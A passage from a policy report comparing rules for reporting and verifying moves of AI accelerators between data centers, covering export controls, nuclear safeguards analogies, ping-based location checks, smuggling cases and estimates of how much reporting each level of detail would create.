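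Companies would file these reports only when there was a problem, whereas nuclear operators also report routine activity. If a company moved 512 accelerators between two permitted data centers in Japan and every check succeeded, it would have nothing to report. This saves a great deal of paperwork, but if BIS received no report, it could not tell from that alone whether all the chips were in place or a company had failed to report a problem. Euratom avoids this by requiring operators to report even when nothing has changed.

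Section 6(c) of the bill could fill part of the gap. It would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help enforce export controls now and could help verify a treaty later. The record would have to be updated after every move, including moves within a company. Otherwise, like a register of first deliveries, it would miss later moves.

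Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, has two other complaints. The first is that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which a company could prepare for if it knew the date. The objection is sound, since nuclear safeguards include short-notice random inspections to prevent such preparation. But "periodic" doesn't stop Commerce from choosing dates at random, so the detailed rules could fix this weakness.

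The second complaint is that the deadlines are too long. The original bill of May 2025 gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms, half as long as the committee's text allows. Commerce would also have two years from enactment to assess more advanced mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and the advanced ones as late as December 2030. Many of the accelerators now on sale would be out of date by then.

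The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost the government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, or $2 million a year. That might pay for writing rules and handling reports, but it would pay for few Commerce inspectors to count accelerators around the world.

### Moves inside the United States, Europe and China

None of these American rules covers a move between two data centers inside the United States. Trucking a rack from Texas to Virginia is not an export, and the term "in-country transfer" covers only transfers within a foreign country. The Chip Security Act would not change this. A version that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June applies to chips going "to or within a foreign country".

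The AI Diffusion Rule's guidelines would have given BIS some information about domestic computing power. An American company with worldwide status would have had to state its total computing power to show that no more than half of it was abroad. Moving the rack from Texas to Virginia would not have changed that total.

An earlier attempt, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, applied directly to domestic sites. It required Commerce to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster report its existence, location and total computing power. The initial threshold was 10^20 operations per second in a single data center, equal to about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. BIS proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before they became mandatory. The requirement would have applied to only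 a few giant sites, and it would have recorded the clusters without tracking hardware moving in and out.

The European Union collects information about far smaller data centers, but for energy policy. Under rules adopted in 2024, operators of data centers whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts report to a European database by 15 May each year. That threshold is equivalent to about 500 H100s, at roughly one kilowatt for each chip with its share of the server and cooling. Operators report information including location, floor area, installed power and electricity use, but they don't list their accelerators. If a company moved 5,000 accelerators from Frankfurt to Munich, the database might show a change in electricity use at both sites the following May.

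The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the computation used to train a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations, or after the developer learns that it will. The notice concerns the model, which the developer could have trained on rented accelerators anywhere in the world.

We know of no published Chinese rule that requires operators to report moving accelerators between data centers. Officials may still know about such moves, because the government could get this information from state-owned operators without publishing a rule. But without a published rule, a treaty could not rely on reports that Chinese companies already file.

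### A treaty that approves every move

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, goes furthest. Governments would declare each "covered chip cluster", a group of accelerators with more computing power than 16 H100s, and bring these clusters together in facilities that an international body monitors. In the American unit, 16 H100s have a TPP of 253,312, so the draft's threshold is about 1/47 of the one in the November rule. The draft's threshold also applies to all users, while the American one counts only what goes to companies from a few countries.

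The draft would require 14 days' notice for every transfer, even a domestic one, which is similar to the nuclear rule for exports. The international body would also have to approve each transfer, so the rules for domestic transfers would be stricter than the IAEA's rules for exports.

For a move on 1 July, the draft would require notice by 17 June, while a nuclear inventory change report would be due on 30 August, 74 days later. Advance notice would give inspectors time to arrange to watch the loading, seal the truck and count the accelerators on arrival, whereas a report in August would only let them compare two records of the move weeks after it ended.

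The rule is this strict because the threshold is low. Suppose a monitored data center sent out one server with eight H100s each month, each to a different address. No address would have a covered cluster, but 96 accelerators would have left monitoring within a year, and someone could later bring them together. If the international body had to approve each departure, it could ask why the servers were leaving and where they were going, though it could not ask about accelerators that a government had left out of its first declaration.

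### Registries and random checks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) surveys methods that different treaties could use. One combination is a registry of chips with random physical checks, which needs fewer inspectors than watching every site but works only if the registry is up to date.

Suppose that a registry is updated once a year and that, by the time inspectors arrive, companies have innocently moved one chip in ten to another site. If the inspectors choose 20 chips at random, the chance of finding all of them at the listed address is only 12 percent:

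0.9^20 = 12 percent

Nearly nine times out of ten, they would find at least one chip missing even though nobody had cheated. They would then have to follow it to its new address, and a real cheat could give them the same explanation as everyone else. If companies reported their moves quickly enough that only two chips in a thousand had a wrong address, an honest registry would usually pass:

0.998^20 = 96 percent

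A missing chip is therefore strong evidence of cheating only if companies report their moves promptly.

Some proposals focus more on who owns the chips. In 2023, Shavit suggested a directory linking each chip to its owner, and the registry in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also begins with transactions.

An ownership register needs far fewer entries than a location register, since a chip may change buildings several times before anyone sells it. It also suits limits on how much computing power one company or country may own. But a cloud company with 50 data centers could move its accelerators among them without changing the register. If inspectors wanted to see a particular chip, they would have to ask the owner where it was, and the owner could delay answering while bringing it back from somewhere else.

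A finance company may own accelerators that a cloud company operates in a third company's building for a customer in another country. A register for a training limit would need to list at least the operator and the building, so that inspectors know whom to contact and where to go. A register for export control would also need to list the customer.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the main rules and drafts with nuclear practice. Only the draft agreement would require a report when a company is about to move an accelerator between two of its data centers in the same country. The other texts tie reports to a change of user, a failed check or a regular date.

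| Rule or draft | Who reports | What triggers the report | Level of detail | How fast | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear inventory change report | Operator, through the state authority | Material enters or leaves a material balance area, or its quantity changes there | Batch | Within 30 days after the end of the month | IAEA |
| November 2026 rule: licence for remote access | Exporter, reexporter or transferor, including a data center's owner or operator | Export, or change of use or user abroad, to supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China, other embargoed countries or Macau | Total computing power, with linked sites added together | Before the transaction; within 90 days for existing services | BIS |
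| November 2026 rule: American companies in five countries | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | Transaction that would otherwise need a licence | Not given in the rule's summary | Not given in the rule's summary | BIS |
| AI Diffusion Rule guidelines (2025, never enforced) | Validated company | Fixed dates; planned move between countries; theft or loss in transit | Quantity and type of chip at each site | 1 February and 1 August; 60 days before a move; within 30 days of an incident | BIS |
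| Chip Security Act (bill) | For Commerce to decide | Check that fails to rule out diversion, or evidence of tampering | Covered chip product | For Commerce to decide | BIS |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Company with a very large cluster | Acquiring, developing or possessing the cluster | Location and total computing power | Quarterly, as BIS proposed | Commerce Department |
| EU energy reporting | Data center operator | Fixed date | Site total, without a list of chips | By 15 May each year | European database |
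| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Government | Planned transfer, including a domestic one | Chips in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | 14 days before the move | International body, which must approve |

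## Can a reported chip location be checked?

A transfer report is useful only if someone can discover when it is false. In 2026, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes how, after the real servers had gone, the group allegedly prepared for an inspection by setting out non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

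If that account is right, an inspector who counted the servers and read the stickers would have found everything in order.

### Smuggled chips and their paperwork

Estimates of how many chips have reached China illegally vary widely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated about 100,000 for 2024 alone. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) adds that the figure could be from tens of thousands to one million, depending on the model's assumptions. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures computing power instead of counting chips, and estimates 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000.

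Epoch AI counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations. The bottom of its estimated range is close to that figure, so the true total could be that low only if investigators had already found almost all of the chips.

Smugglers also leave traces in records they don't control. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, used trade data and other records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of about $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. A register that ignored small consignments could therefore have missed many of them.

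These cases show that false paperwork can get past sellers and regulators. We can't estimate from them what share of records is false, because we hear only about the smugglers who got caught. The chips in these cases also crossed a border. A false report of a domestic move would be easier to produce, since the shipment wouldn't go through customs. CNAS (2025) suggested that BIS require a notice whenever a controlled chip changes owner. Investigators would then have more records to compare, but someone would still have to physically check for the chips.

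### Georgetown's comparison of location checks

In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in October 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five families of methods for checking a chip's reported location. They judged the methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

| Family | How it works | Met all four criteria? |
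| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical inspections | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspections | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
| Video inspections | An inspector watches through a camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a list of the hardware | No |
| Geolocation | Satellites, network connections or signal delay indicate where the chip is | Only signal delay |

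Every method that failed was not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. The researchers recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

To compare the two that passed, they simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what physical inspections and signal-delay checks would cost in each and how many diverted chips each method would detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any scenario. Feldgoise also said that the delay method has serious limitations and that inspections are still a useful supplement, especially for following up a lead.

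A ranking that holds in every scenario doesn't depend on a single guess about prices or smuggling rates, but it can still depend on assumptions that all the scenarios share. The study also concerned export controls. Inspectors may instead want to know which of two neighbouring data centers has a chip, and the cheaper method may be unable to determine that, however much they spend.

### From signal delay to distance

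A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to measure how long the reply takes. In ping-based location verification, a landmark server, which is a trusted machine at a known address, sends the chip a ping. The chip replies with a signature made with a secret key stored inside it, so the server can identify which chip answered.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, according to the forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. The reply has to make the journey in both directions, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

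Maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance through fibre |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 milliseconds | 20 km |
| 1 millisecond | 100 km |
| 6 milliseconds | 600 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km |

A verifier could allow for links faster than ordinary fibre by using the speed of light in a vacuum, which makes each distance 50% longer.

This is good enough for most export-control questions. If a chip answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it isn't in mainland China, which is well over 1,500 km away. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. GPS signals also have trouble getting through data center walls.

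A slow reply is less informative because it may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested or indirect connection. An owner can deliberately delay replies, but this only widens the area where the chip could be, and AI Frontiers points out that an area covering most of the globe would look suspicious.

Verifiers can narrow the area where a chip might be by assuming ordinary network speeds instead of the physical limit. The forum post assumes that real connections take 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, so a 6-millisecond reply means a chip about 100 km away. At the speed of light in fibre, the same reply could come from 600 km away. An owner with an unusually fast private line could therefore make a chip look closer than it is.

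Several landmarks can narrow the location further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats network delay as insufficient by itself and as a complement to other evidence.

### Two data centers 20 km apart

Pings are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to CSET figures cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so a chip could be anywhere in a circle of about 3,200 square kilometres. Dozens of data centers in Northern Virginia are less than 32 km apart.

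| Reported move | Approximate distance | Could pings confirm it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between buildings on one campus | 1 km | No |
| Between two sites in Northern Virginia | 20 km | No |
| Frankfurt to Munich | 300 km | Yes, with a landmark near either city |
| Dallas to Northern Virginia | 1,900 km | Yes |

Pings can thus check many domestic moves, but not the short ones, and cloud companies often build several data centers in the same region.

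The same limit affects the search for hidden data centers. In the earlier example, a state sent 5,000 of West's accelerators to a secret site. If inspectors ping every accelerator on the lists at the same moment, the state can't hide the shortage by trucking chips between East and West, because each chip replies only once. But the 5,000 chips at the secret site can reply too. Their replies will be too slow if the site is 1,000 km from West, but if it is only 10 km away, they will look right and inspectors will have no reason to visit.

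A landmark inside each data center could, in principle, solve this. A round trip of a hundredth of a millisecond would mean the chip was within 1 km of the landmark. But the chip also needs time to compute its signature, and the verifier would have to know that time very precisely and be sure that the owner couldn't shorten it. Someone would also have to check that nobody had moved the landmark.

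Cost is a smaller obstacle. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks worldwide at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. At that price, a landmark in each of 1,000 large data centers would cost $25 million a year, excluding the cost of protecting the landmarks.

These checks depend on the chips' secret keys. James Petrie, a chip security specialist, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's keys are on the chip and difficult to remove without highly specialized tools. A government might have those tools. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by tiny physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. An adversary who controlled a landmark server could also falsify its timings, whether the chip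 was identified by a key or by its hardware.

### While the chips are switched off

A chip in a truck or a warehouse can't respond to a ping. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that pinging can't detect diversion in transit, the period between a shipment report and a receipt.

Physical tracking can cover some of that gap. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts a 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips they thought might be headed to China. Chip companies have also had employees follow production runs from the factory to the destination, a practice that Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls expensive and prone to abuse. Neither method would be practical for every rack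 a cloud company moves across town.

Transfer reports help a verifier interpret a chip's failure to respond. If 512 accelerators stop responding on 2 February, they may be broken, switched off, in transit or being smuggled. A report that they left East that day and should reach West by 5 February gives the verifier a date to try again. If they respond from the right region on 6 February, the verifier knows that they still exist and are running. Somebody still has to visit West to confirm that they are there and not at another site nearby.

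### Six checks that could start within a year

In their IAPS study of near-term methods, Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways of verifying a chip's location, all of which could be in use within about a year. They had export controls in mind, so the last column of the table covers how each method would work for two data centers in the same area.

| Method | Effectiveness rating | Could it tell nearby sites apart? |
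| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing chips through export documents | Low | Only if the documents are true |
| On-site inspection | High | Yes |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Yes, if the video is genuine |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Yes, if the video is genuine |
| Random requests to send in a chip | High | No |
| Pings | High | No |

In the document check, an auditor would trace a random sample of chips from manufacturer to final facility through contracts, internal transfer forms, transport logs and intake records. Avellar and Grunewald expect this to work only against cheats of low to moderate sophistication, because people can forge documents. In addition, most records that BIS already holds describe past shipments rather than what is in a building today.

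Video is cheaper than a visit, but an operator could use AI to fake it. The auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack.

In a random return request, BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to get them back in time, but the method reveals little about domestic moves because an owner who had moved chips to an unreported site in the same city could easily meet the deadline.

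The two research groups may also disagree about how secure such requests are. Avellar and Grunewald rate their security highly but acknowledge that an owner could put the right serial number on the wrong chip. CSET's researchers rejected mail-in inspections, which work in much the same way, on security grounds. The Super Micro allegations support CSET's caution.

Site visits have the same weakness, but an inspector has more ways to deal with it. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet, examine stickers for tampering and test whether the machines work. They suggest checking serial numbers first, then having a powered-on chip prove its identity with its key. An inspector who does both at West learns which chip is there and which building it is in.

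### How many servers to check

Inspectors don't have to examine every server. Suppose a register lists 10,000 servers and 1 percent of them are missing. Each random check has a 99 percent chance of finding a server in its place, so the chance that 300 checks will turn up at least one gap is:

1 − 0.99^300 = 95 percent

The smaller the missing share, the more checks inspectors need:

| Servers missing out of 10,000 | Share missing | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap |
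| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 500 | 5% | 59 |
| 100 | 1% | 294 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,588 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 6,316 |

The table assumes that inspectors never check the same server twice, which is why the 1 percent row has slightly fewer than 300 checks.

A sample of a few hundred is adequate for a rule about AI projects that use thousands of accelerators. But under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, three missing servers could be a violation, and inspectors would have to check nearly two thirds of the register to have a good chance of detecting it.

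The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage of missing servers depends little on the size of the register. If 1 percent of 100,000 servers were missing, about 300 checks would still be enough, but that 1 percent would be 1,000 servers, with 8,000 accelerators at eight per server. To detect 100 missing servers in the larger register, inspectors would need about 2,950 checks. If a treaty body kept its sample at 300 while the world's stock of chips grew, larger and larger losses could go undetected.

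Travel is the main difficulty. If the 10,000 servers are spread evenly over 50 data centers, checking 300 servers at random will send inspectors to nearly every site. Inspectors could travel less by choosing five sites at random and checking every server there, but if all the missing servers belong to one site, the inspectors have only a 10 percent chance of choosing it. Pings require no travel, which probably explains part of their advantage in CSET's simulations.

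The calculation also assumes that inspectors can recognise a gap. If replicas fool them half the time, they need about twice as many checks, and if they accept every sticker, no number of checks will help.

Out-of-date addresses can also make an honestly kept register fail, and larger samples make this more likely. If two in a thousand addresses are wrong, 20 checks will usually find no errors, but 300 checks will find at least one about 45 percent of the time.

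### The industry's objections

Chip companies have questioned whether location checks are practical. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated, according to Transformer. Some critics said major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Hoefer argued that real-time tracking could not work at scale because it would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation.

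Supporters reply that the chips already contain the necessary keys, so Nvidia would mainly have to update their built-in software. IAPS has estimated that this would cost less than $1 million and could take as little as six months. Engineers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s.

Representative Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurances would be weak evidence on its own. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about the assurances and that, according to Foster, the company's representatives never put them in writing.

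Nvidia's later actions are better evidence. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and prove where they are. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use the tool. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That equals about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count.

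Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start, which chips it will cover or what will happen to companies that refuse. According to Voltgrid News, Fleet Intelligence relies on signed identity reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which would leave out the H100s already in use.

So it now seems technically possible to check chip locations. The industry's complaint that the technology is "untested" is still partly valid, because a tool that works for 100,000 GPUs with cooperative owners may not work against a government that is trying to falsify locations.

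Nvidia also worries that foreign customers might distrust chips that someone in the United States can locate, and buy from Huawei instead. Supporters of the Chip Security Act at the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, reply that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That might reassure customers, but a government that wanted to use the data to check routine transfer reports would need a separate right to see it.

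## How often chips move, and what each level of detail would cost

How much work transfer reports would create depends on how many accelerators a country has, how often they break and how often companies move them. Researchers have published good estimates of the world's stock, and several operators have published failure data. We know of no public count of moves between data centers, so any workload estimate has to assume one.

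### Stocks, owners and places

In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These five companies would therefore file a large share of the reports.

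Country totals are much harder to find. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover which countries the chips are in. It also counts a chip when the maker delivers it, sometimes to a server assembler, which can be weeks or months before the chip is running in a data center. Company accounts don't give country totals either. Customers with headquarters in the United States provided 78 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, but the company notes that it may ship the hardware elsewhere.

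Most new hardware travels in large units. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the 72-chip rack as the usual configuration for newer Nvidia chips. Amazon, AMD and Google also have rack-scale systems (Chu, Patel and Nishball, *Vera Rubin*, 2026).

The evidence on older hardware is mostly anecdotal. According to the blogger Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Google says that some of its eight-year-old TPUs are still fully used. These statements suggest that accelerators stay in service for a long time, but they don't show whether the accelerators stay in the same building. Some are certainly resold, since *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand GPUs, but one cluster isn't enough to estimate the size of the resale market.

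Operators could supply better numbers. Meta, for example, already tracks how often it swaps hardware, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). Before choosing a reporting rule, a government could ask its largest operators how many accelerators they moved between sites last year.

### Failures and repairs

There is more public data on failures because one faulty accelerator can stop a training run that uses thousands. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Of 678 interruptions, 214 came from a GPU or its memory. If each server held eight GPUs and every one of these faults led to a replacement, the annual rate would be:

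2.3 × 365 × (214 ÷ 678) = 265 GPU faults per 1,000 servers

265 ÷ 8,000 = 3.3 percent of GPUs

The true replacement rate may well be lower, because restarting the job often solves the problem. *Leto* (2026) cites data from ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs where restarting the training processes resolved 73 percent. If those shares applied to Meta's GPU faults, 0.9 to 2.6 percent of GPUs would need replacing each year. One bad machine can also cause many interruptions, as when Meta traced 37 cases of corrupted numbers to seven servers.

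But the 3.3 percent leaves out some GPU faults. Meta's list has 122 failures of devices attached to a server's internal data connection, and some of those devices were GPUs. Counting all 122 would raise the rate to 5.2 percent.

Rates at other clusters vary widely. The second-hand cluster in *DumpsterCluster* had 58 incidents in a year, but its operators replaced only one of the 128 GPUs, or 0.8 percent. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures in 55 days among 504 new Nvidia B200s, equivalent to 22 percent a year. However, ten of those failures had error codes for which the standard remedy is a restart, reset or reboot.

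At the high end, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. That would be 24 to 60 percent a year, although accelerators may account for only some of the failures.

The failure rate in one Meta cluster varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 per 1,000 server-days within a year, according to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024). Meta also swapped GPUs there about three times as often as in a second cluster, possibly because the jobs it ran there were more demanding.

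Returns to the maker are rising, but the public figures are in dollars. Nvidia paid $894 million in warranty claims in 2025, up from $81 million in 2024, according to Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026). Claims rose from 0.17 percent of product sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90 percent in the fourth. We can't convert these amounts into a number of accelerators, because they include gaming cards and the cost of a claim varies.

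### A country with a million accelerators

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 accelerators, about 5 percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's worldwide count. The estimate of its workload rests on these assumptions:

- The accelerators are spread evenly over 50 data centers, with 20,000 in each.
- Companies move 5 percent of them to another data center each year. This figure is a guess.
- Another 3.3 percent develop a fault each year, go back to the maker and are replaced. This is the rate from Meta's data if every fault leads to a replacement.
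- A truckload is 512 accelerators.
- The sending and receiving data centers each report a move.

| Unit | Number relocated in a year | Reports from both ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Server of 8 | 6,250 | 12,500 |
| Rack of 72 | about 700 | about 1,400 |
| Truckload of 512 | 98 | 196 |

Repairs add 33,000 departures and 33,000 arrivals, so chip-level reporting would produce 166,000 entries a year from the data centers alone. Repairs account for two fifths of those entries but nearly all of the separate events. Nationwide, a truckload of relocated accelerators moves about twice a week, while 90 faulty accelerators leave data centers each day, nearly two from each.

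This makes it harder to save work by reporting in larger units. A server-level register would need only 12,500 reports for relocations, but repairs would add 66,000 more if the operator also had to report each faulty accelerator removed from a server and each replacement installed. In a rack-level register, repair reports would outnumber relocation reports by almost 50 to one.

The relocation and repair rates matter most, and both are uncertain, so the next table shows the number of chip-level entries at different rates. The highest repair rate is IBM's lower figure of 2 percent a month applied to accelerators, which probably overstates the traffic.

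| Relocated each year | 0.8% repaired | 3.3% repaired | 24% repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 36,000 | 86,000 | 500,000 |
| 5% | 116,000 | 166,000 | 580,000 |
| 20% | 416,000 | 466,000 | 880,000 |

In the middle case, this one country would send about a fifth as many entries as the IAEA received from all countries in 2019, and in the highest case it would send more than that worldwide total.

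The table leaves out new deliveries, which any register would have to record. If the country's stock grew by half in a year, 500,000 accelerators would arrive, far more than the number relocated or repaired in the middle case.

Computers can easily store this many entries, so the main cost is staff time to resolve those that don't match. If the makers reported their end of each repair, the middle case would have 116,000 transfers to pair. If software failed to pair 5 percent of them, as with domestic nuclear transfers, and each failure took an hour to resolve, staff would need 5,800 hours a year, the work of three or four people. Their salaries might total about $250,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

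A government could therefore afford chip-level reporting, even if our estimate is several times too low. The stronger objections are not about cost: suspicious moves could go unnoticed among thousands of routine repair entries, and the register would contain a detailed history of each company's hardware.

### Five levels of detail

A company could report moves by chip, server, rack or consignment, or send only a total for each site twice a year. A consignment report covers everything that travels together, with a file of serial numbers attached. In the table, each data center sends away its faulty accelerators in one shipment a month and receives the replacements in another, which adds 1,200 consignment reports a year.

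| Level of detail | Relocation reports a year | With repairs | Smallest loss the reports can reveal | What a reader learns about the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip | 100,000 | 166,000 | 1 accelerator | The history of each chip and how often chips fail |
| Server | 12,500 | 78,500 | 1 server | When and where it moves servers, and how often it repairs them |
| Rack | 1,400 | 67,400 | 1 rack | When and where it moves racks, and how often it repairs them |
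| Consignment with serial numbers | 196 | 1,396 | 1 accelerator | The same moves as chip reports, with repairs grouped by month |
| Site total | 100 | 100 | None with certainty, since a lower total may reflect a sale or scrapping | The size of each site |

Server and rack reports would not reveal that accelerators had been removed from inside a server. If someone took one accelerator from each of the 6,250 relocated servers, every server would still arrive under its own number, and the reports would not show that 6,250 accelerators were missing. Technicians open servers all the time, which they don't do with fuel assemblies.

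Larger racks could make this worse. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* predicted that the rack would replace the server as the unit of repair in newer Nvidia systems. If so, staff might take all 72 accelerators in a rack out of service to fix one, and the rack number would not show whether the same 72 came back.

How much a missing unit matters depends on the rule. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. The table shows how long different amounts of missing hardware would take to reach that limit, assuming the hardware runs at half its maximum 8-bit speed.

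| Missing hardware | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
| --- | --- |
| 1 H100 | 32 years |
| 8 H100s (one server) | 4 years |
| 16 H100s | 2 years |
| 72 B200s (one rack) | 64 days |
| 5,000 H100s | 2.3 days |

A register that can't detect a loss smaller than a full rack is too coarse for this treaty. It could be enough for a rule about projects that use thousands of accelerators if inspectors also check inside the racks.

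Reporting less detail protects a company's secrets only partly, because even a site total reveals where the data center is and how large it is, which a competitor or military planner would most want to know. Serial numbers also reveal the equipment's age, and repair entries reveal its reliability, which would interest customers and chip makers. A register could protect the reliability information by keeping repair entries separate and limiting who can read them.

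Consignment reports with serial numbers can identify a single missing accelerator, and they require less than a hundredth as many filings as chip reports. Matching still takes work, because a file of 512 numbers is more likely to contain a mistake than a single entry. But the correct numbers would still match, and staff would discuss one file with the company instead of several reports.

The operator could also keep the file of serial numbers and send the authority only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. Any later change to the file would change the code, and inspectors could ask to see the original during a visit. This would protect the operator's records, but the authority could no longer search for the same serial number at two sites.

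### Choosing the accounting area

The number of reports also depends on what counts as a move. If a chip register followed the nuclear rule, operators would not report moves inside an accounting area. That area could be a hall, a building, a campus or all of an operator's linked sites.

Suppose each of the 50 data centers is a campus with four buildings, and each building has four halls. Ten companies own five campuses each. In a year, they move 100,000 accelerators between halls in the same building, 50,000 between buildings on the same campus and 50,000 between campuses. Of the accelerators moved between campuses, 40,000 stay within the same company. All of these figures are made up.

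| Accounting area | Number of areas | Accelerators in each | Relocated accelerators reported | Relocated accelerators not reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall | 800 | 1,250 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Building | 200 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Campus | 50 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| An operator's linked sites | 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 190,000 |

Larger areas save a lot of paperwork, but they make a loss harder to trace. If a stocktake finds chips missing, investigators have to search an area that holds 1,250 accelerators in the first row of the table and 100,000 in the last.

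An area that covers all of an operator's linked sites would also hide borrowing between East and West, because chips trucked between them would never cross a boundary and the operator would not have to report the transfers. American export rules count linked data centers together when measuring what a customer receives, but a register of locations should list them separately.

The building is also an awkward unit for tracking chips used in large training jobs. According to Salpekar and colleagues, a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several data center buildings, which Meta joins into a single network. If those buildings share one spare-parts store, routine repairs would constantly move chips between them.

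The campus seems the best default. It often has a fence and a few gates, so inspectors can see what leaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes cameras to check that declared chips don't leave. Pings usually can't tell two buildings on a campus apart, so smaller areas would depend on inspections anyway. There should be exceptions for buildings separated by public roads and for halls that different companies rent in the same building.

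Spare accelerators may need an area of their own. The IAEA's handbook suggests splitting a fuel fabrication plant into three areas, for incoming material, processing and finished products. This separates disagreements over deliveries from losses in processing, and it keeps large stocks from obscuring those losses. A data center campus could likewise separate its installed accelerators from the storeroom and repair workshop, where loose accelerators are easiest to steal.

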